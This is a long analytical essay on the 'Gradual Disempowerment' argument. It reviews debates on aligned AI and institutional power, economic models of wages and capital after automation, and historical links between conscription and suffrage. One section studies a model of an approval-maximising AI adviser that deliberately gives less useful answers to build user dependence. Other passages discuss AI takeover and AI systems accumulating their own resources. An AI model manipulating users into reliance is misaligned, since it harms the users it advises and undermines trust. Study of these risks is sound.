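Duvenaud's second reason in the interview was that people might not be allowed to have truly aligned AI. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help its user build a bomb. It is harder to say whether it should help organise a protest so effective that it brings down the government, and the government is unlikely to be neutral about this. Duvenaud thinks states might keep fully obedient AI systems for themselves and leave everyone else with "the hobbled civilian versions".

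This is a serious objection to the idea that everyone will have loyal representation, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's main point. If the government's AI obeys the government, the people who run the government are still in control. Most people would have lost their influence to other people, which Greenblatt was already worried about. The paper's conclusion requires those rulers to lose control as well.

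### Do leaders run their institutions?

Kulveit's reply in the forum discussion addresses this step. He wrote that institutions, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems, and that institutions are less devoted to human interests than they appear. If the AI is loyal to the institution, the people at the top may not be able to redirect it.

In his view, chief executives and prime ministers have much less freedom than Greenblatt assumes. They do what keeps the company growing or the state strong, and avoid anything too obviously harmful to shareholders or citizens. They respond to pressure from all sides and act on their own preferences where they can. A leader gets money and status for serving the institution, and usually comes to believe sincerely in what it needs. If a prime minister decided to slow down automation, the party, the treasury and the generals might replace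 them.

Kulveit also doubted that people would get candid advice. He imagined someone asking a wise and harmless AI about the future. The AI politely replies that humanity is losing its influence and that the remedy is a massive reform of the government. It then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, and offers advice on mental health instead.

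Kulveit (2025) developed the argument a few months later in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI representative, and argues that this would help at the margin but not solve the problem. States and corporations pursue their own goals, so they also compete for influence. For the sake of argument, he assigns 60% of the world's present "agency" to individual humans, 20% to corporations and 20% to states.

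The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times as capable. The split is still 60/20/20. Now suppose it makes individuals ten times as capable, but corporations and states twenty times, because they can afford better models and are allowed to use them more freely. The individuals' share falls from 60% to about 43%. So individuals' share can fall even if their representatives are useful, as long as the institutions have better ones.

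Greenblatt could object that the division treats people as outsiders to their own organisations. Corporations belong to shareholders, who get richer when the corporation does. He argued in the forum that shareholders and board members would want to keep their power and could vote to do so. In his view, handing an entire organisation to an AI that served its mission statement would be "crazily disempowering" for the people who run it, and most of them would be too savvy to do it. If a few organisations did go wrong, others could use the courts against them.

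The stock market provides some support for Greenblatt. The typical shareholder knows very little about what her companies are doing, and even a chief executive may understand only part of it. Yet shareholders still receive the profits, and people buy shares because they expect to. Apparently, institutions can be very complicated and hard to steer and still make their owners rich.

The owners of AI depend on institutions that people run. Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, asked why owning the AI would not strongly protect humans, since all the profits would flow back to them. Duvenaud cited the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a counterexample. They owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs personally, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth.

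The comparison shows that owning the most valuable things in one economy does not guarantee owning the most valuable things in the next. But a lord with one of Greenblatt's AI advisers would have heard early enough that he should sell some fields and buy cotton mills. Duvenaud didn't draw a strong conclusion from the example. He said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting some small share forever, but that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

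### A cost paid once or every year

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, made his case to Greenblatt with a hypothetical contest. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans on the first team ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while those on the second ask for the same thing on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that the first team would win but that its humans would no longer be in power.

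He thought that real organisations would face the same choice. An AI system might simulate a long meeting in seconds, so a company that stopped for days while its managers discussed the result would not survive. Leaders who cared most about surviving the next few months would hand over more and more decisions to AI and feel more powerful as they did.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why staying in charge should mean giving up so much. He thought the second team's AI could seek power just as the first team's could. It could run the company, make the investments and negotiate at full speed, and the humans would only have to decide, eventually, what to do with the proceeds. He thought keeping them alive in the meantime would take very few resources, although others in the discussion thought it might take a lot for a while.

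Greenblatt accepted that caution could be a serious disadvantage if alignment were still unsolved. In his scenario, two AI companies are racing, and the careful one may be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. It pauses for a month to work on alignment, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. Greenblatt gives the alignment work an even chance of succeeding, so the careful company wins with an AI it controls only one time in six. Without the need to pause, it would have won half the time.

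Greenblatt argued that the company would bear this heavy burden once, and that the resulting disaster would be a failure to align AI rather than evidence that aligned AI was insufficient. He thought the underlying disagreement was over whether the alignment tax would be permanent, as Krueger expected, or temporary, as he himself expected.

It is easy to underestimate how much slower growth differs from a one-time loss. If two groups start with equal resources, but the careful group grows at 8% a year and the other at 10% because the careful group keeps spending resources to keep humans in charge, the careful group falls further behind every year. If it instead lost 20% of its resources at the start and then grew as fast as its rival, it would always have 80% as much as its rival.

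| Years from now | Careful group's share with a permanent tax | Careful group's share after losing 20% once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| 50 | 29% | 44% |
| 100 | 14% | 44% |
| 200 | 2% | 44% |

For about the first twelve years, the permanent tax is the better option. After that it is worse, and keeps getting worse for as long as the growth gap lasts. A two-point difference in growth is enough to make the careful group almost irrelevant, even if nobody attacks or cheats it.

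At 8% a year, the slower group's resources still grow to about 47 times their original size in 50 years, so its disempowerment is relative. This becomes dangerous if the faster group can use its larger share to take what the slower group has, by force or by outbidding it for land and energy. Krueger's contest includes this danger by allowing only one survivor.

Which case is realistic depends first on what the careful group's caution requires. If people must approve decisions one by one, the burden is permanent and probably grows, because the machines keep getting faster relative to people. If the group mainly needs to find out whether its AI is trustworthy, it may be able to do this once and then let the trusted AI build and check its successors.

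Krueger doubted that anyone could get this assurance without a large sacrifice. Even a well-aligned AI might tell its owners that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and ask them what to do. Some owners would say yes. Those who refused would fall behind, while those who accepted ten such offers in a row, with the same odds each time, would have about a 35% chance of ending up with an aligned system. If every new generation of AI brought the same choice, a sacrifice that looked like a single one would have to be made repeatedly.

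The size of the gap also depends on governments. A law requiring every company to keep the same safeguards would stop the careful group from losing ground to domestic competitors, though it could still lose ground to foreign ones. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about states, arguing that if some give up some of the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people have the least influence.

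Researchers could eventually gather evidence on this disagreement by comparing companies that require human approval for large decisions with similar companies that don't, over several generations of AI models. It would support Greenblatt if the difference in growth shrank with each generation, and Krueger if it stayed the same or widened. The comparison would have to account for well-run companies, which may be more likely to keep safeguards, and for the occasional careless company that grows quickly until something goes badly wrong.

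Krueger's argument doesn't fit the paper's claim well. He told Greenblatt that he was more interested in cases where alignment was not perfectly solved because he thought them more realistic, and they probably are. But if a company loses control because it couldn't afford to keep checking its AI, the problem is that alignment was too expensive. Such cases are a good reason to worry about gradual disempowerment, but they do little to show that people would lose control even if AI systems were reliably and cheaply aligned.

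### Advisers that seek approval

Greenblatt's objection assumes that people will have advisers who are on their side. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August 2026 by Adam Oberman of McGill University and Mila, presents a mathematical model of a less loyal adviser. This adviser is an AI system that can only talk, and many people would consider it safe because its user is always free to ignore it.

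The central quantity in the model is ε, the fraction of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the way alone.

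In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. It tries to maximise approval. The less useful answer gets less approval in that round, but people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so every later answer gets slightly more approval.

In Oberman's numerical example, the adviser loses 0.1 units of approval by giving the less useful answer. Given to a new user, that answer also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In an endless relationship, the extra approval is worth 0.19, which is more than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser gains by building dependence. In a session of 15 rounds, the extra approval is worth 0.097, which is too little to make up the loss, but in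 16 rounds it is worth 0.102, which is enough. In the endless relationship, the adviser's best policy is to build dependence for 64 rounds and then stop, by which point the user is following its advice about 47% of the time.

An inspector who tested the adviser on the first day would find nothing wrong, because ε would still be zero. Oberman shows that no test at launch can guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last. A fixed cap on influence would limit how much the user loses of what they could once secure alone. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build dependence. Neither measure would undo the effects of bad advice the user had already followed.

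None of this refutes Greenblatt, because the adviser in the model wants approval, while the one he describes wants what is good for the user. Oberman's measure of disempowerment includes a credit for an adviser's real help, so a person with a good adviser can have a net gain. But the model also measures power by what people could secure if the adviser said the worst things it could and they had a fallback plan that doesn't use the advice. By that standard, reliance generally reduces a person's power even when the adviser is kind and the person is doing well, because doing well depends on the adviser's goodwill.

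The model is more useful as a warning about Greenblatt's starting point. If companies train assistants to earn good ratings, users may mistake an adviser that is good at being liked for a loyal one. The model contains no data on real products, so it can't show how often this happens. It also covers only one person and one adviser, and Oberman says its guarantees do not extend to society. Oberman leaves out changes in what the person wants, which are the main concern about culture in "Gradual Disempowerment". A cap on influence also depends on an institution to enforce it, and the people in that institution will have AI advisers too.

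Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligned AI is insufficient, but they do not prove it. Their case is strong for AI that serves institutions, since an obedient system will carry out a bad policy as reliably as a good one. It is much less certain if people have loyal and capable AI systems of their own. The conclusion then depends on agreements remaining difficult to reach even with excellent advisers, or on human control remaining a disadvantage that competitors can avoid. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thought people would most likely lose some of their influence gradually and then lose the rest through a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover.

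## Economic models of wages, ownership and demand

People in the United States earn about 60% of national income by working, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to argue that people steer the economy both as workers and as consumers, since a firm can't produce much if nobody will work for it and goes out of business if nobody buys from it.

Most people depend mainly on their earnings to spend. If AI does the work, households lose their wages, and their spending falls unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Software may also take over many economic decisions, such as which supplier a firm uses or which brand a shopper sees first.

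Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on employers to replace people with AI. One is competition, which Krueger and Greenblatt argued about. Another is that software is easy to copy. A firm with one good AI tax adviser can run a hundred copies day and night, paying only for the computing, instead of having to find a hundred people who have trained for years.

Governments also tax and regulate human work more heavily than work done by software. Suppose a clerk earns 40,000 a year and the employer pays another 8,000 in social security contributions. Software that does the job for 45,000 is cheaper for the employer, although it costs more than the clerk's salary. Finally, people and firms may stop investing in skills they expect machines to have soon. If students think AI will translate contracts perfectly in ten years, few will spend five years learning to do it, and law firms may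 then turn to AI sooner because they can't find translators.

That last pressure could partly correct itself, since a shortage of translators would raise their pay and attract some students back. Governments could remove the tax advantage. Copying and competition would be harder to address, and how far they push wages down depends on how much work machines still can't do.

### Wages when the tasks run out

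Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built the model that inspired the wage chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They divide all human work into tiny tasks and rank these by complexity, which roughly means how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers ranks very low, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, even though people find it easy. In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, and that limit rises exponentially. New occupations fit the same ranking because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, reads, judges and rewrites, which people did long before chatbots.

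They also assume that doing more of one task is of little use without more of the others. Automation then pushes wages up, because cheap machines do everything else and workers become the bottleneck. But it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, which eventually have too many of them.

The turning point depends on how many machines there are. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the number of workers. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker would. Workers earn more than machines as long as

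K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise to almost seven times their original level as the automated share of tasks goes from zero to 83%, then fall by about 85% by the time it reaches 91%. At 80%, wages are still rising, so a worker would have good reason to think that automation was going well. After about 91%, an employer can fill the next opening with either a person or a machine, and has no reason to pay the person more.

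This example holds capital fixed. In reality, people would invest more as machines became more useful, and more capital raises wages for work that only people can do. Korinek summarised the result in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race. In two of them, all tasks are eventually automated, after 20 years in one and five in the other. These match the ends of the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In the 20-year version, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. With the model's parameters, the wage settles about 64% below its starting level while output grows by 18% a year. The chart in the 2025 paper has this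 shape.

The other two simulations are more encouraging, because machines can never do every task. In one, a sudden burst of automation still makes wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. In the other, automation continues at its traditional pace, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year forever.

Even with an endless supply of tasks, wages collapse if machines take over the remaining human tasks too quickly. The following figures come from Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters, which imply an economy that reinvests 56% of its output in the long run. They are illustrations, and only the first row is close to the average growth of advanced countries over the past century.

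| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Labour's long-run share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | 57% |
| 5% | 10% a year | 29% |
| 12% | 12% a year | Falls towards zero |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | Falls towards zero |

In the 12% case, output grows by 18% a year, so workers get richer very quickly, but their share of income falls almost to zero because wages grow more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh formally state that labour's share tends to one in this case, which must be a slip.

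Societies could also decide to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything, but only if people insisted on having humans do them and paid for it.

### How wages can rise while influence falls

A calculation shows why pay is a poor measure of influence. The average wage equals labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker. Suppose output per worker rises from 100 to 400 and eventually to 2,000, while labour's share falls from 60% to 30% and then to 0.6%. The average wage first doubles from 60 to 120, even though labour's share has halved, and then falls to 12.

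| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Average wage | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| Capital income per worker | 40 | 280 | 1,988 |

Wages double by the middle, then fall to a fifth of their starting level by the end. Workers' influence, as measured by their share of income, shrinks in both stages. Anyone who waited for wages to fall before becoming concerned would have missed the first stage, when workers still had 30% of the income to bargain with.

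At the end, bringing everyone back to 60 would take only 2.4% of capital income and would keep people comfortable. Keeping them as influential as before would be much more expensive, because restoring workers' original 60% share of all income would take about 60% of capital income.

Shares of income and spending are only rough measures of influence. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. After full automation, wages are a negligible part of its income. It also consumes only 44% of output, down from roughly three quarters at the start, because returns on investment are so high. By the measures Kulveit and colleagues use, this household has lost most of its influence, yet it still owns everything and makes all the decisions. Falling labour and consumption shares are therefore worrying only if most people don't own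 the capital, or own it without controlling it.

### Competition for land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people could become unable to afford necessities in a rich economy. They draw on 2018 work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on what happens when machines can fully replace human workers. If people can build more of everything else that production requires, investment may eventually supply enough of it for wages to return to their previous level. But land and some other resources are limited. As machine workers multiply, competition for these resources raises their prices, and most of the gains go to their owners.

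Suppose a family earns 50,000 a year and spends 15,000 of it on rent and energy. Its income then rises to 75,000 and many of the things it buys become nearly free, but rent and energy become six times as expensive. They now cost 90,000, which the family can't afford even though its pay has risen by half and the country is much richer.

In Korinek and Suh's most hopeful simulation, tasks never run out. When they add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines do. The hopeful result therefore depends on people being able to produce more of every important resource.

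Korinek and Stiglitz also considered a more extreme case, in which people can't enforce ownership of AI systems and the systems acquire resources for themselves. The cost of making another AI system keeps falling, while the cost of raising a child doesn't. In the long run the machines outbid people, who may have fewer children because they can't afford the space.

People already own the land, which is a difficulty for this argument. Higher prices would make landowners rich, and those who wanted to stay could refuse to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz feared that many would sell anyway, because machines could pay more and might be more patient, and they suggested that governments might have to forbid such sales. Even owners who refuse to sell may not be able to keep their land. Duvenaud pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that property taxes already push older people out of houses that are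 bigger than they need.

People who rent have a bigger problem, but a land tax is a well-known remedy. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so a government could tax the owners' gains and compensate everybody else without making the economy less productive. Scarcity would therefore make people poor only if the government wouldn't do this or could no longer make the owners pay.

### Human work after full automation

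Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages than Korinek and Suh, but just as pessimistic about labour's share of income. He assumes that computers, with whatever machinery they need, can eventually do all valuable work. People may still do some of it, because computing power is limited and may be more useful on other tasks.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He suggests producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are bottlenecks, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

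In both kinds of work, a person earns at most what it would cost to replace them with computing. If replacing a nurse takes 50 computers, and each would bring in 2,000 a year in another use, a hospital would pay the nurse up to 100,000 a year. Building a billion more computers doesn't raise this limit, because it still takes only 50 to replace the nurse. Output grows with the number of computers while wages eventually stop growing, so labour's share of income falls toward zero.

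Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in early 2023. Computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million to match eight billion brains. Under his assumptions, labour could then receive at most half of all income, and its share would keep falling as people built more computers.

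Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages in the new economy are at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, some workers could move to a zone without AI, work the old way and earn their old wages. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the old economy in his proof has no computers, and human work is its only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation are also no lower than in an economy without machines, but that level is still 64% below their simulation's starting wage.

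A real zone without AI would also need land and energy, which it would have to compete with everyone outside to buy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails when resources are scarce. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own these resources. Landowners would benefit more from this than tenants.

Restrepo expects a gradual transition, with total wages rising throughout, if computing power is the main limit on automation. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's wages, while people in jobs not yet automated earn large premiums. Other economists also find that workers can keep earning an income even if labour's share of total income falls to nothing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that pay need not vanish as automation approaches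 completion, provided that technology makes the remaining workers productive enough or that capital accumulates fast enough.

Restrepo's title comes from his last point, that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but in the future he describes, nobody would miss them. Kulveit and colleagues see this as the central problem, because people whose work is not needed have little bargaining power.

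### The comparative-advantage objection

A common objection is that people will always find work because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. Similarly, even if AI were better than people at everything, people could still be employed in the tasks where its advantage is smallest.

A surgeon hires a secretary because she can't copy herself, but AI companies can build more computers. Restrepo points out that if people specialised in one kind of bottleneck work and machines in another, the machines' output would keep growing while people's output did not, and the economy would run short of whatever people produced. It would then be profitable to have machines do some of the people's work as well. People could keep working, but the cost of the machines would set their wages.

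Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, includes Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and infrastructure they use. Jobs would still exist in principle, because somebody would pay something for an hour of human work.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepts that people would in principle be employable at some wage, but he argues that hiring them has costs beyond the wage because they are unreliable and need supervision. He compares them to 12-year-olds, whom most firms wouldn't want even for a dollar an hour. If a person's work is worth $5 an hour to a firm but checking and correcting it costs $7, the firm would lose money even if the person worked for free. Wiblin, the interviewer, agrees but thinks machines might have to be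 well above human level before people couldn't find jobs at all.

Duvenaud's reply is most convincing for jobs inside fast, automated organisations, where one slow person holds up everything else. It is less convincing for people who work on their own, such as potters, whose pace doesn't slow down an automated system. People whom no company will hire can still cook for each other, teach each other's children and repair each other's roofs. They could keep their own economy going for a long time if they had somewhere to live and could afford the materials, which depends mostly on what they own.

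### Would people own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the income from machines will go to the people who own them. This could hold even if AI systems earned wages, because their owners could copy them cheaply and competition might then push wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stayed above that cost, governments could, according to the critique, tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

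These people would not benefit equally. According to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), the richest 1% of Americans held 50.2% of company shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, and the poorer half held 1.1%. Suppose all the capital income in the wage example went to people in these proportions, and everyone earned the same wage. The average income in the poorer half would be 61 at the start, 126 in the middle and 56 at the end. The average income in the top 1% would rise from about 2,070 at the start to about 99,800 at the end.

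After a twentyfold rise in output, the poorer half of the population would have slightly less wealth than before, and the richest 1% would have about 1,800 times as much as that half, up from 34 times. These figures leave out taxes, as well as homes and pensions, which more people have. They may also understate the gap. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on research in which automation raises the return on wealth and luck lets some fortunes grow much faster than others.

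The shift of income towards owners also affects demand. Poorer households usually spend most of any extra income, while rich ones save or invest more of it. Firms therefore have more reason to make what owners want to buy, or what other firms need, and less reason to make goods for poorer households, such as cheap furniture. These effects would concentrate power among owners, whereas Kulveit and colleagues make the further claim that even the owners could lose control.

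In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to supply this missing step. Like Duvenaud, he starts from the decline of the landed aristocracy, then gives five reasons why something similar could happen again.

An economic revolution changes which capital is most valuable, so owning most of today's wealth doesn't mean owning most of tomorrow's. Investing in everything is also hard, because much of the growth happens in new companies that outsiders can't buy into. In August 2025, Duvenaud gave the example of Anthropic and xAI, whose shares ordinary investors had no direct way to buy. Investors also can't tell exactly what each new venture is worth, so they can't set terms that capture all the profit, and some of it goes to whoever runs the venture.

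These losses compound over successive rounds of investment. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round, they keep about 90% of it after ten rounds but only 37% after a hundred. If they lose half each time, they keep less than 0.1% after ten. Millidge thinks that incumbents in today's economy probably capture less than half of new value. He also argues that shareholders have little control over managers even now, and would have less over AI managers that were faster, smarter and better at coordinating.

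This explains well how particular owners lose their position, but it explains less well how humanity could, because the value that leaked from the aristocrats went to other people. For people as a whole to lose out, AI systems have to keep some of what they earn and reinvest it for themselves. Millidge assumes that such independent systems will exist, but he sees little direct economic incentive to build them instead of systems that follow human wishes. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. The leaks would help these systems grow once they existed, but don't create them.

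Readers of Millidge's post found other weaknesses. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and land, and that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. A third thought that people would probably keep most of the capital if they could align AI without making it less competitive. An aristocracy whose managers and workers were all devoted to enriching it would have done much better. This objection to the points about information and control seems right to me, but it assumes that alignment will continue to have little effect on competitiveness, which is what Krueger and Greenblatt disagreed about.

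Whether AI systems can own property is partly a matter of law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for corporations run by AI, considers the objection that such corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere regardless, and that protection against some kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes what might happen if AI systems accumulated capital but respected human property. People could have their own economy alongside the AI one, perhaps with fairly little inequality, but its share of the total would gradually vanish. Millidge expects something similar, with most people living much better than they do now. Both describe relative disempowerment, and people would remain safe only as long as AI systems continued to respect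 their property.

### What the models leave out

Economists usually assume that property rights will be respected. In the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, markets are competitive, contracts hold and nobody seizes anything. These assumptions are reasonable for studying wages, but Kulveit and colleagues' main worry is that the loss of wages would change who makes the rules. Because these models hold the rules fixed, they can't confirm or rule out such a change.

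The omission could make the models too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Voters whose wages collapsed might demand a share of the capital, and might get it if they acted while employers still needed them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would reduce output by a growing fraction. All of these policies need a government willing and able to impose them on the people who would pay.

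In the last column of the wage example, a 2.4% tax on capital income would replace all the pay that workers had lost. We can't tell from the models whether the owners would let a government collect it.

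## Historical cases: when states needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers

Whether a government would tax AI owners to benefit everyone else depends on whom it has to please. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to please ordinary people because citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs guards and has to worry that they might change sides or that a crowd might storm the palace.

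If need is what made governments responsive, people should generally have fared better in periods when rulers depended on them more.

### Replacing the people who run a state

A government that depends on taxes on its people's work has a financial reason to support education and innovation. That reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to those that depend on oil revenue.

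The police and the army restrain a government in two ways. Their members come from the population, so a government that treats the population badly enough risks a coup, or may have nobody to defend it against one. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons have no family ties to the population. AI may also let a state predict unrest and stop it early, which would make revolt less effective as a last resort.

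Officials also use judgement when they apply the law. A benefits clerk may accept a form that arrives a day late because the claimant was in hospital. AI could draft statutes, decide cases and process forms. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. In their more extreme scenario, the law becomes so complicated that citizens need a machine's help to deal with it.

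Governments would face much the same pressure as firms to cut costs and keep up with rivals. Software would also apply rules consistently across offices. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the result could look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. Citizens might still vote, but a government that depended on them less would lose less by ignoring them or cutting back their rights.

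But human discretion is an unreliable protection. The clerk who accepts one late form may reject another because he dislikes the claimant, and soldiers have often fired on crowds when told to. Two events in 1989 show how much can depend on who refuses. In October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the waiting East German forces did not shoot. Earlier that year, Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government arrested him, and the army cleared the streets anyway, killing hundreds of people at least.

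Xu's refusal failed because the government could find other commanders. A government with autonomous weapons could get around such refusals much more often, so this part of the paper's argument seems sound. It is less obvious that depending on ordinary people made governments serve them.

### Soldiers and the vote

In his 1990 history of European states, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers built their governments largely to fight wars. War required men, money and supplies, and rulers often had to bargain with the people who had them. Those bargains helped create rights and institutions that nobody had planned. Kulveit and colleagues rely on Tilly for their claim that dependence on citizens made states more inclusive.

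Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* that modern democracy came from wars that required both manpower and money, so rulers had to satisfy both the poor and the propertied. They also argue that earlier democracies quickly collapsed once the elite no longer needed citizens to defend it. Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), a blog post about the book, quotes them asking whether the alliance will hold if "the role of the masses in protecting the nation-state diminishes". They were asking about modern warfare, but the 2025 paper raises almost the same question about AI.

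The paper's ancient examples, Athens and Rome, are less straightforward, because neither clearly shows an elite withdrawing rights from people because it no longer needed them. Athens lost its democracy in 322 BC because Macedon defeated it and imposed a property qualification for citizenship. The late Roman Republic needed soldiers as much as ever, but many of them relied on their generals for land and money and were willing to march on Rome for them.

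Modern armies are a better test, because the need for soldiers changed for reasons that had little to do with democracy. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies lived mostly off the land they marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry the men and their food. In wartime, armies averaged about two million more men after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a campaign. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged under 2% in each of the three previous centuries, rose by about two percentage points.

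After 1970, as guided missiles made precise long-range strikes possible, that share fell back to roughly its old level. A lot else changed around both dates, including the arrival of nuclear weapons. But Onorato and colleagues also found that countries put more of their people under arms when they had more kilometres of railway, and fewer when they had cruise missiles. They found no general jump in army sizes after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army.

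The great powers therefore needed millions of ordinary men for little more than a century, and most of them gave ordinary men the vote during the same period. The timing matches much less closely in individual countries. The conscription dates below come from Onorato and colleagues, who call conscription universal once the law neither exempts property owners nor lets anyone pay for a substitute.

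| Country | Universal conscription | Equal vote for all or nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1813 | 1918, for its own parliament |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1793–94, then 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912, with a higher age limit for some |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | White men mostly by the 1830s, Black men in the South effectively in 1965 |
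| China | 1953 | No competitive national elections |

Men in Austria, Japan and Russia waited between 39 and 52 years after universal conscription began for an equal vote, and Prussians waited more than a century. In France and the United States, most men could vote long before lasting universal conscription began. Italy and Britain fit the theory best. Italy's 1912 law made illiterate men wait until they were 30 to vote, unless they had done military service. Britain's 1918 act let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

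In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested statistically whether conscription was linked to democratic reform, using data from 1817 to about 2000. They excluded countries where all men could already vote, which left 1,371 observations, each covering one country for one year. These included 47 cases in which governments extended the vote to poorer men. Conscription made such extensions more likely, but only during wars. They found no link between conscription and women's suffrage or other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscript armies protected democracies from coups.

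These results help distinguish between two explanations. If rulers extend the vote because they fear armed men, reform should be most likely just after a war, when soldiers have stopped fighting but still have their weapons, and it should go beyond the vote. If the vote is compensation for risking one's life, reform should come during the war and go to the people who fight. The evidence fits compensation better, although 47 reforms are not many to divide between war and peace and between conscript and volunteer armies. Ingesson and colleagues also cite research showing that autocracies are more likely than democracies to introduce conscription, so a ruler can evidently need millions of soldiers without giving them any say.

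Fear of revolt also seems to have mattered. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938. They couldn't measure governments' fear directly, so they used revolutionary events in other countries as a proxy, since these would have alarmed rulers and encouraged their opponents. With one more such event somewhere in Europe, the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries rose by about two percentage points, and the odds of a suffrage reform rose by 75%. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year were 3%, this would raise it to about 5%.

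Countries that were ready for reform anyway might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen estimate that unmeasured differences of this kind would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the ones they measured to explain their main result completely. They think this is very unlikely. They also found some evidence that war led to reform, so fear and compensation may both have contributed.

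Their model suggests how AI could change a government's choice. When a ruling group faces a likely revolt, it prefers extending the vote to using force if

σ > (y(A) − y(D)) / (1 − β).
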